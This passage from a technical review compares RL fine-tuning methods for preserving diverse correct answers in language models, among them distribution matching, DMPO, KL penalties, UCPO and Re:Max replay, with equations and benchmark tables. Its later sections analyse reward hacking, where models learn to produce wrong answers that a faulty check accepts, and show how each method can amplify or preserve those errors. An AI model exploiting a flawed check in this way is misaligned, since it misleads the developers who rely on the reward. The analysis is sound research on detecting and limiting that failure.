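Recovery on causal graphs depended on the settings, ranging from 17.6% with groups of 4 to 43.9% with groups of 16 and the best ε. It fell to 25.6% with groups of 32 and the same ε. All of these results beat GRPO. The paper's molecular results are harder to interpret. On one task, REINVENT found only one high-scoring molecule in 5,000 evaluations, but in GX-Chen's experiments it found its first 100 in about 1,400 evaluations on a task of the same name.

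The method needs a program that identifies which answer a response gives. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, all correct responses count as the same outcome, so the scaling does not help preserve different solution methods. In the paper's grid experiment, the trained policy kept both outcomes but used only a few of the paths to each. The method also does not apply directly to PPO with a value model, because the updates then depend on predicted rewards instead of answer counts.

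### Aiming at the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues use the filtered reference model as their target. Filtering removes wrong answers and keeps the original proportions among correct ones. A language model can't sample from this target directly, but the target probability of any correct response is easy to estimate. It is the reference model's probability for that response divided by the reference model's success rate on the question, which can be estimated from samples that training already produces.

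They then train the policy with the reward

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\ M\right)$$

where p is the target, and the limit M is 10. The parameter α selects a measure of divergence between the policy and the target. At 0 it is the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL. Wrong responses always earn −1. Suppose the target probability of a correct response is 100 times its probability under the policy. With α at 0.999 it earns 0.005, hardly more than the 0 earned by a correct response in the right proportion, so the method resembles ordinary pass/fail training. With α at 0.25 it would earn about 31, which the limit cuts to 10.

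Kruszewski and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. They trained on about 10,000 theorems and drew 256 proofs for each of 200 new ones. The table compares each trained model with its starting model:

| Training | Theorems newly proved in at least 80% of attempts | Theorems no longer proved at all | Theorems proved for the first time |
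|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| Matching with α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| Matching with α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |

With α at 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods tested, but it became reliable on far fewer theorems than GRPO. The strong KL penalty prevented losses equally well and made slightly more theorems reliable. Matching is therefore more useful for choosing a balance between reliability and coverage than for avoiding the trade-off. All the evidence comes from one task and one starting model, as Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge. Training with α at 0.5 or below was unstable without the limit M.

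Li and colleagues take a cheaper approach in distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which compares responses only within a group. The target share of response i is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/T)}$$

where T is a temperature, usually near 1. DMPO calculates the policy's own share q_i in the same way from the average log-probability per token. It then adds the average of (p_i − q_i)² to GRPO's loss. Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to the forward KL. But all the responses come from the policy itself, so a mode missing from the group can't enter the target, and a forward KL would penalise exactly that omission.

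The per-token average also causes the problem seen in FlowRL. For one response's share to be e times another's, their average log-probabilities must differ by 1 nat per token. If both responses are 400 tokens long, the policy is then e^400 times as likely to sample one as the other. Matching the shares exactly therefore wouldn't make the policy sample in those proportions.

DMPO improves results. Li and colleagues tested it on optimisation puzzles such as finding short routes, scoring each valid solution against a standard solver's. On puzzles presented as images, DMPO averaged 43.1%, GRPO 38.4% and FlowRL 38.9%. On mathematics, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%. Using the matching term alone gave 38.5% on the image puzzles, almost the same as GRPO, so the benefit came from combining the two. These scores measure the quality of answers, not how many different good answers a model can give.

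### Modes that matching misses

Even a method with the right target can fail to find all the modes. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) demonstrates this with a chain of 100 positions. The policy starts at the first position and decides at each one whether to stop or move on. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. A perfect GFlowNet would stop at each end 34% of the time.

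At first the policy stops with probability 0.5 at every position, so it has about one chance in 10^30 of reaching the far end. It soon learns that stopping at the start earns a high reward, which makes long walks even rarer. Trained on its own samples, the GFlowNet reached the far end only after about 190,000 attempts and had not converged after 200,000. This is a larger version of the last row of the three-answer table, where the loss at the missing mode is huge but the policy almost never samples that mode.

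Malek and colleagues add a second GFlowNet whose reward includes the main GFlowNet's loss, so that it favours samples where the balance is worst. The main GFlowNet then trains on samples from both. On a difficult sequence-generation task, this method found more than 40 times as many valid modes as the baselines.

FlowRL has failed in a similar setting. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* trained FlowRL and GRPO on a small grid with four equally good regions, and each settled on one region despite an entropy bonus. Inverse probability scaling kept all four, but it also depends on sampling. If every response in a group gives the same correct answer, their scaled rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group about the alternatives.

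Matching can therefore slow or prevent the loss of modes that the policy still samples, if the loss function moves the policy towards the target. Training needs responses from another source to learn modes that the policy has stopped sampling or never found. The 50 demonstrations in the 2023 arithmetic experiment supplied such responses, which is one reason they had such a large effect.

### What the robustness theorem covers

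Hu and colleagues based their claim of robustness on Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about policies trained to maximise average reward plus the policy's entropy, H. GFlowNet training has the same objective when the reward being averaged is log R.

The theorem takes its simplest form when the policy makes one choice from a finite list. Let r be the training reward and r̃ the true one. The guarantee covers every r̃ that satisfies

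$$\log \sum_y \exp\left(r(y) - \tilde{r}(y)\right) \leq \epsilon$$

for an allowance ϵ, and promises that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde{r}] \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) - \epsilon$$

A policy that maximises reward plus entropy therefore has the best guaranteed result over all the rewards in the set.

Every term in the condition's sum is positive, so the true reward r̃(y) can't be lower than r(y) − ϵ, where r(y) is the training reward, for any response. If ϵ is zero, the true reward must be at least as high as the training reward for every response. In the three-answer example, the training rewards for A, B and C were 2, 1 and 1, and the worst reward that meets the condition makes all three worth 4. A spread-out policy is safe against this adversary because it collects some of the increase whichever answers receive it. A policy that always answers A might miss the increase, since the adversary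 could put it on B and C.

The theorem therefore covers true rewards that are higher than the training reward or only slightly lower. Reward hacking usually involves a large overestimate for a bad response. In the 2023 arithmetic task, the log reward of a repeated question exceeded that of a correct chain by about 9.3. A true reward that ranked the repetition below the correct chain, without changing the correct chain's reward, would need an allowance of more than 9.3. If the policy mostly writes the repetition, the theorem then guarantees little more than the repetition's own low value. When a pass/fail check accepts a wrong response, it overrates that response by 1, the full range of the reward.

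### Matching a faulty reward

There is a more basic objection to the claim of robustness. A policy that matches its target faithfully will produce bad responses as often as the faulty reward specifies. With a pass/fail check, the result depends on which target the developer chose. The filtered model keeps accepted errors at the share they had in the reference model. MARA and inverse probability scaling give every accepted answer an equal share, treating each answer here as a single response:

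| Probabilities under the reference model | Accepted errors, filtered model | Accepted errors, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 0.39, one accepted error 0.01 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Right answer 0.10, one accepted error 0.30 | 75% | 50% |
| Right answer 0.20, nine accepted errors at 0.01 each | 31% | 90% |

Equal shares help when a single error dominates, but they do serious harm when the check accepts several rare errors, as a weak set of programming tests might. A method that makes unlikely good answers more probable does the same for unlikely bad ones that pass. The inverse-probability paper acknowledges that more diversity can preserve undesirable modes if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

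The filtered model is safer, but whether matching it works better than ordinary training depends on whether ordinary training would increase or reduce the errors. In Moya's digit-replacement task, GRPO raised the hacked share from about 56% to 98%, whereas perfectly matching the filtered model would have kept it near 56%. In the single-digit multiplication task, ordinary training removed most of the accepted errors when each question had its own wrong answer, and perfect matching would have preserved them.

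The main mathematics, code and proof experiments on these methods can't answer the question, because they treat the training check as correct. The closest to a direct test is MARA's chat experiment, in which a second reward model scored the answers. Without MARA, training with the RLOO algorithm scored 15.56 on the training reward and 1.28 on the second model's scale. The two versions of MARA scored slightly lower on the training reward, at 15.42 and 15.33, but higher on the second model's scale, at 1.45 and 1.60, with standard errors of about 0.1.

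One would expect that pattern if a broader target reduced overoptimisation, but the second reward model may share the first one's faults, and the result comes from one small model. A stronger test would repeat Arunkumar's feature-citing task with a matching loss instead of the GRPO-style one, since a program can compute the true reward for that task.

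## Keeping diversity while still maximising reward

A developer can also keep PPO or GRPO and protect variety, for example by strengthening the penalty, weighting responses differently or storing past answers. Most of these methods need little extra computation. Many use the check to choose which answers to protect, so they inherit its mistakes.

### A stronger penalty, or a different one

The simplest change is to raise β, the weight of the KL penalty. At the optimum, equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds as in the reference model, so a larger β should preserve more of that model's variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried six values from 0.001 to 0.3 on ModeBench with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the Pantry domain, the untrained model was already varied, with a PCMD of 0.91, and training with β at 0.3 gave a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%. In algebra, the same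 β gave a PCMD of only 0.10 and a pass@8 of 20.7%, compared with a pass@8 of 81.6% for their own method, Re:Dr. A strong penalty works well when the reference model is already good and varied, but otherwise it mostly prevents learning.

Li and colleagues found a similar limit in *The Choice of Divergence* (ICLR 2026) when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries. With a penalty weight above 0.02, the model learned no better than one trained without a penalty. At 0.01, the penalty helped on BIRD, the test set that matched the training data. But on mathematics, which the training did not cover, average pass@k was 48.5%, compared with 52.4% after plain GRPO and 60.4% before training. A penalty computed on database questions does not directly protect mathematical ability, but that doesn't explain why the model did worse with the penalty than without it.

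The alternative is the rehearsal method mentioned earlier. Before training, the starting model, Llama, answers each question eight times. Questions it gets right at least six times go into a rehearsal set, and the others get ordinary clipped updates with no penalty. The loss on the rehearsal set is only the divergence from the starting model, estimated on a stored correct solution, and doesn't include the reward. With a forward KL, this loss is −log π(y) plus a constant, where y is the stored solution, so minimising it is supervised training on the model's own earlier solutions.

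The other version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If u is the stored solution's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(u \log u - (u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}\right)$$

Differentiating this with respect to log π gives the strength of the pull back towards the solution, which is about 0.12 when u is 0.3 but only 0.02 when u is 0.01. The forward KL always pulls with strength 1. For a 500-token solution, u falls below 0.01 if each token becomes just 1% less likely, so the Jensen–Shannon version should protect long solutions less. In practice, the two versions did about equally well.

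Both versions improved on GRPO, but neither brought BIRD pass@16 back to the starting model's 75.0%. When Li and colleagues put every question in both sets, pass@16 rose to 76.6% but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. Rehearsing only the 692 questions (out of 8,958) that the model got right all eight times gave nearly as high a pass@16 (73.5%) and much higher single-attempt accuracy (61.4%). The method needs extra sampling before training, but it doesn't run a reference model during training.

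### Entropy bonuses and a looser clip

An even spread over correct answers is the optimum only in the limit as the entropy bonus shrinks to zero, although Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that it is the unique optimum whenever the bonus is small enough. With a bonus of weight h, the optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(R/h), where R is its reward, so wrong responses always keep some probability. Wrong texts also far outnumber correct ones. If one text in 10⁵⁰ were correct, h would have to be below about 0.009 for correct texts to have even half of the probability. A larger bonus would favour nonsense, which helps explain why Lochab and colleagues found the results sensitive to the bonus's weight.

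DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, instead raises the upper clipping bound. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists its settings as 0.20 for the lower bound and 0.28 for the upper, with no KL penalty. A token could then rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.30 in 14 rounds of updates, instead of 19 with an upper bound of 0.20. The change needs no extra computation, but it weakens only one of the effects that narrow a policy. In the database experiments, DAPO's pass@16 was slightly higher than GRPO's on BIRD (69.0% against 67.7%) but lower on Spider, a second test set (76.7% against 80.6%). The higher bound also made training crash when Li and colleagues used it for Llama on mathematics, so they returned to 0.20.

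PrAg-PO pairs each question with a randomly chosen instruction about how to reason, and rewards the model for following the required format. With ordinary prompts, accuracy collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, but with varied prompts it kept improving beyond 2,000. When Lu and colleagues removed the format reward, the model ignored the instructions and accuracy collapsed at about step 1,500. The solutions seem to vary mostly in presentation. In the paper's example, three differently formatted solutions to one problem all relied on the cube roots of unity.

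### Rewarding sets of answers and skipping solved questions

A pass@k objective rewards a set of k responses if at least one of them is correct. If P is the pass rate on a question, the objective is 1 − (1 − P)^k, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient of P multiplied by

$$k(1-P)^{k-1}$$

For k = 8, this weight is 3.8 at a pass rate of 10%, 0.06 at 50% and less than a millionth at 90%. The policy's updates therefore come mainly from questions it rarely solves.

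The weight is the same for every correct answer to a question, so it does not favour rare methods over common ones. MaxRL gives more weight to successes on questions the model rarely solves, but d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that, in a model with one logit per answer, it follows the same average path as Dr. GRPO on any one question, at a different speed. The argument extends to any weight that depends only on the pass rate. In the earlier example with two correct answers, the odds would be 5.8 to 1 when the pass rate reached 81.5%, whichever of these objectives the developer used. Such methods can preserve variety by stopping earlier on each question or by reducing the damage their updates do to other questions.

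Chen and colleagues make the stopping explicit. The simplest version ends training after 5 passes over the data instead of 20. Another skips questions with at least six correct responses out of eight. Their full method, Bayesian boundary gating, allows for the uncertainty in a small sample. It starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely, updates that belief after seeing eight responses, and computes the expected value of k(1 − P)^(k−1). With k at 16, their setting, the weights work out as follows:

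| Correct responses out of eight | Weight of the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 or more | none, because the value falls below the cut-off |

The method saves gradient computation on skipped questions, but the model still has to answer them because its answers determine which questions are skipped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method also loses some single-attempt accuracy. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the gated model scored 75.6% on a single attempt, compared with 77.5% for GRPO, but its pass@256 was higher, at 96.6% compared with 93.0%.

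### Sharing credit among correct answers

Uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, does distinguish between correct answers. It maximises

$$\log P - \tau\, \text{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

where q gives each correct answer's share of the correct responses, u is an even spread over all correct answers, and τ sets the strength of the second term. They justify the even spread with an argument about robustness. If up to s of the m correct answers become unusable, a policy that spreads its probability evenly keeps at least 1 − s/m of it on usable answers, and no other policy can guarantee as much.

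In practice, UCPO leaves the advantages of wrong responses alone and divides the credit for the n correct ones unevenly. It multiplies the GRPO advantage of correct response i by n·w_i, where

$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j)}$$

Suppose the two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and a group of eight responses contains three A's, one B and four wrong answers. GRPO gives every correct response an advantage of 1. With τ = 0.2, UCPO gives each A an advantage of 0.93 and the B an advantage of 1.20. The total advantage for A falls from 3 to 2.8, and the total for B rises from 1 to 1.2.

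A still gets more credit than B, so its lead keeps growing. With exact probabilities and one logit per answer, the log odds between A and B grow at 1 − τ times the GRPO rate. The update also vanishes when every response in a group is correct. Lochab and colleagues prove that the even spread is the unique optimum of their objective, but redistributing credit this way only slows the move away from it. Following the objective's own gradient would start to narrow the gap between A and B once the pass rate exceeded 1 − τ.

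When responses are long, the least likely correct response in a group gets nearly all of the extra credit, because the probabilities of two long texts can easily differ by a factor of a billion. That response may use an unusual method, or it may just be wordy.

The table collects results from three set-ups. Results are comparable only within a set-up, because the models, questions and number of attempts differ. Accuracy is measured on the model's single most likely answer in the first set-up and averaged over sampled answers in the other two.

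| Model and task | Training | Single-attempt accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters; BIRD database queries | None | 42.4% | pass@16: 75.0% |
| | GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| | DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| | Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% |
| | Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% |
| | Rehearsal, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B; five mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | 34.1% | pass@64: 68.4% |
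| | Entropy bonus in the objective | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| | Entropy bonus in the advantage | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| | Pass@k objective | 28.8% | 71.1% |
| | Less weight on easy questions | 31.8% | 71.6% |
| | UCPO | 33.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B; OlympiadBench mathematics | None | 28.5% | pass@256: 78.5% |
| | Less weight on correct responses | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| | The same, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% |
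| | The same, skipping questions with 6 or more right | 37.9% | 77.2% |
| | The same, with Bayesian gating | 37.1% | 78.5% |

UCPO has the best balance in the middle group. On two other models, its pass@64 was about 3.5 points higher than GRPO's, while its single-attempt accuracy was 2.0 points lower on one and 0.2 points higher on the other. Its correct solutions were also the most varied: 21.5% of the expressions in a solution did not appear in the others, compared with 18.2% for GRPO and 18.7% for the pass@k objective. This difference is real but modest, as expected from an update that slows the narrowing without reversing it. The pass@k objective lowered single-attempt accuracy by 4.7 to 6.7 points across the three models, which is hard to justify unless someone can check many answers.

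Chen and colleagues counted an OlympiadBench response as correct if any of its boxed expressions matched the answer, which could favour a model that boxes several guesses.

### Replaying one example of each solution

All the methods that reweight fresh responses have the same weakness, which is that they can't reinforce an answer the policy has stopped producing. Re:Max, published by d'Aliberti and colleagues in October 2026, stores such answers. For each question x, it works as follows:

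1. The policy writes 16 responses. The check accepts or rejects each one and identifies the mode of those it accepts.
2. MaxRL computes the usual advantages. If two responses are correct, each gets +7 and each wrong one gets −1.
3. For every accepted mode that is new, the algorithm stores one example in a buffer for that question. A buffer holds up to 16 modes, and nothing ever leaves it.
4. The algorithm takes the next non-empty buffer in a fixed rotation, usually one for a different question, and computes the replay loss on its examples.
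5. The optimiser makes one update using the MaxRL loss and a small multiple of the replay loss.

The replay loss for a buffer B is

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} \frac{\log \pi(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

where e_c is the stored example of mode c and |e_c| is its length in tokens. Minimising it makes every stored example more likely. Each mode counts once, even if the policy has found one of them a thousand times and another only once.

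In the one-logit-per-mode model, replay changes a stored mode's logit in proportion to 1/k − π, where k is the number of stored modes and π is the mode's probability. As π approaches zero, the size of this update becomes proportional to 1/k, whereas the update from fresh responses disappears. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored mode can vanish under these idealised conditions. Replay can't find new modes, so the rest of training has to discover them.

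They compared Re:Max with eight other training methods on ModeBench, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five runs per domain. Dr. GRPO is the baseline:

| Method | How it treats variety | Average change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Re:Max | Replays each mode equally | +0.320 |
| GAPO | Favours modes that are rare in the group | +0.225 |
| SetPO | Rewards responses that differ in meaning from the rest of the group | +0.066 |
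| MaxRL | Favours rare successes | +0.020 |
| UCPO | Shares credit among correct responses | below +0.01 |
| Semantic-MaxEnt | Adds a bonus for modes seen rarely so far | below +0.01 |
| RLEP | Replays past successes without balancing modes | below +0.01 |
| GRPO | No special treatment | below +0.01 |

Re:Max also raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO. GAPO did better than Re:Max on Pantry, but its gains were limited to a few domains. UCPO's poor result here is consistent with its better result in mathematics. It needs groups that contain different correct answers, and these runs seldom produced them.

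The experimental set-up may partly explain the size of Re:Max's lead. Each update used fresh responses to only one question, which may make ordinary training collapse faster, whereas Chen and colleagues used batches of 1,024. The comparison methods also ran at fixed settings that weren't tuned for ModeBench. However, when d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned the Dr. GRPO baseline, replay's advantage remained large on the two domains they reported.

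Much of the benefit comes from storing even one successful mode. Adding a buffer that holds only one mode to Dr. GRPO raised average pass@8 from 44% to 71% and PCMD from 0.004 to 0.218. The full buffer raised them to 80% and 0.372. Replaying modes equally, rather than in proportion to how often the policy found them, added about 0.3 modes per question in eight responses but had no clear effect on pass@8.

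With a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per domain, adding replay to MaxRL (Re:Max) raised pass@8 from 40% to 82% in graph colouring. In algebra, MaxRL ended with no correct responses, while Re:Max reached 74%. On Pantry, the two finished within two points of each other, and Re:Max was slightly less diverse.

Replay helps less when the check doesn't distinguish between methods, as on ordinary mathematics questions. It still raised Dr. GRPO's pass@32 on AMC 2023 from 76.7% to 85.0%, but MaxRL reached 85.0% without it. Replay added only 2.4% to training time in the runs d'Aliberti and colleagues measured, and the largest buffers took up less than half a megabyte. Replay also needs a reliable rule for deciding which solutions count as different, which is harder to provide than the extra computing.

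### When the check accepts wrong answers

ModeBench's checks are exact, so Re:Max's results there come from training without accepted errors. If the check does accept a wrong answer, the algorithm stores it like any other new mode. The one-logit-per-answer model makes it possible to work out what follows. Let λ be the strength of replay relative to the reward updates, and suppose the buffer holds two accepted answers. Their odds then change at the rate

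$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - P - \lambda)$$

where P is the pass rate according to the check. The more common answer pulls ahead as long as the failure rate, 1 − P, is greater than λ. After that the gap closes until the two answers are equally likely. Nothing in the equation depends on which answer is right.

In the earlier example, the accepted answers start at 0.30 and 0.10, and one of them is wrong. The table gives the hacked share, with τ at 0.2 for UCPO and λ at 0.05 for replay:

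| Update | Error starts at 25%: after five steps | In the limit | Error starts at 75%: after five steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient ascent | 15% | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| UCPO | 17% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Replay of both answers | 16% | 50% | 84% | 50% |

Replay prevents a common error from taking over completely, but it also brings back a rare error that ordinary training would have removed. UCPO's update slightly slows both the growth of the common error and the decline of the rare one. If a developer optimised UCPO's stated objective exactly, either error would end at 50%, as it does with replay.

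The outcome is worse when the check accepts more wrong answers than right ones. A mathematics question has one correct final answer, but a check that accepts near misses may pass many wrong ones. If the algorithm identifies modes by their final answer, a full buffer could hold one right answer and 15 errors, so 94% of the replay would be errors. The robustness argument for UCPO also becomes an argument against it here, because the accepted errors are the answers that prove unusable, and an even spread gives them most of the probability.

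Single-digit multiplication would be a good test of Re:Max, because ordinary training removed most of the accepted errors when each question had its own wrong string. Re:Max would store and rehearse both the correct product and the wrong string once the policy had produced them, so the share of hacked answers should rise towards 50% with enough training.

Giving extra weight to hard questions also risks reinforcing wrong responses that the check accepts. Suppose a check passes 1% of wrong responses. On a question that the model truly solves half the time, about 1% of the accepted responses are wrong. On a question it truly solves once in 200 attempts, 67% are wrong. Pass@k objectives, Bayesian gating and MaxRL all emphasise questions the model rarely solves. If only one response in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is 15 under MaxRL and 0.94 under Dr. GRPO, whether or not it is correct.

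Skipping questions the model already passes stops a wrong answer that the check accepts from becoming more likely, but it also stops the right answer from overtaking it. A strong KL penalty tends to preserve the reference model's errors, as it did in the multiplication task. The rehearsal method from *The Choice of Divergence* can store an accepted error before training begins, and questions in the rehearsal set get no reward updates that might correct it. Mesh Learning, which balances the gains of different solution methods, also relies on the check to decide which responses are correct. Entropy bonuses and a looser clip make it easier for a rare accepted error to spread, although they don't specifically protect accepted answers.

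The replay buffer could make these errors easier to find because it lists each accepted mode once, however rarely the policy produces it. Random audits of accepted responses tend to miss rare errors. In the 0.5-billion-parameter runs that added replay to Dr. GRPO, the buffers held an average of 1.15 to 6.88 modes per question, depending on the domain. With 384 training questions, a reviewer would have about 440 to 2,640 examples to review in each domain. The developer would then have to delete the errors from the buffer and stop the check from rewarding them, or they would be added again the next time the check accepted them.
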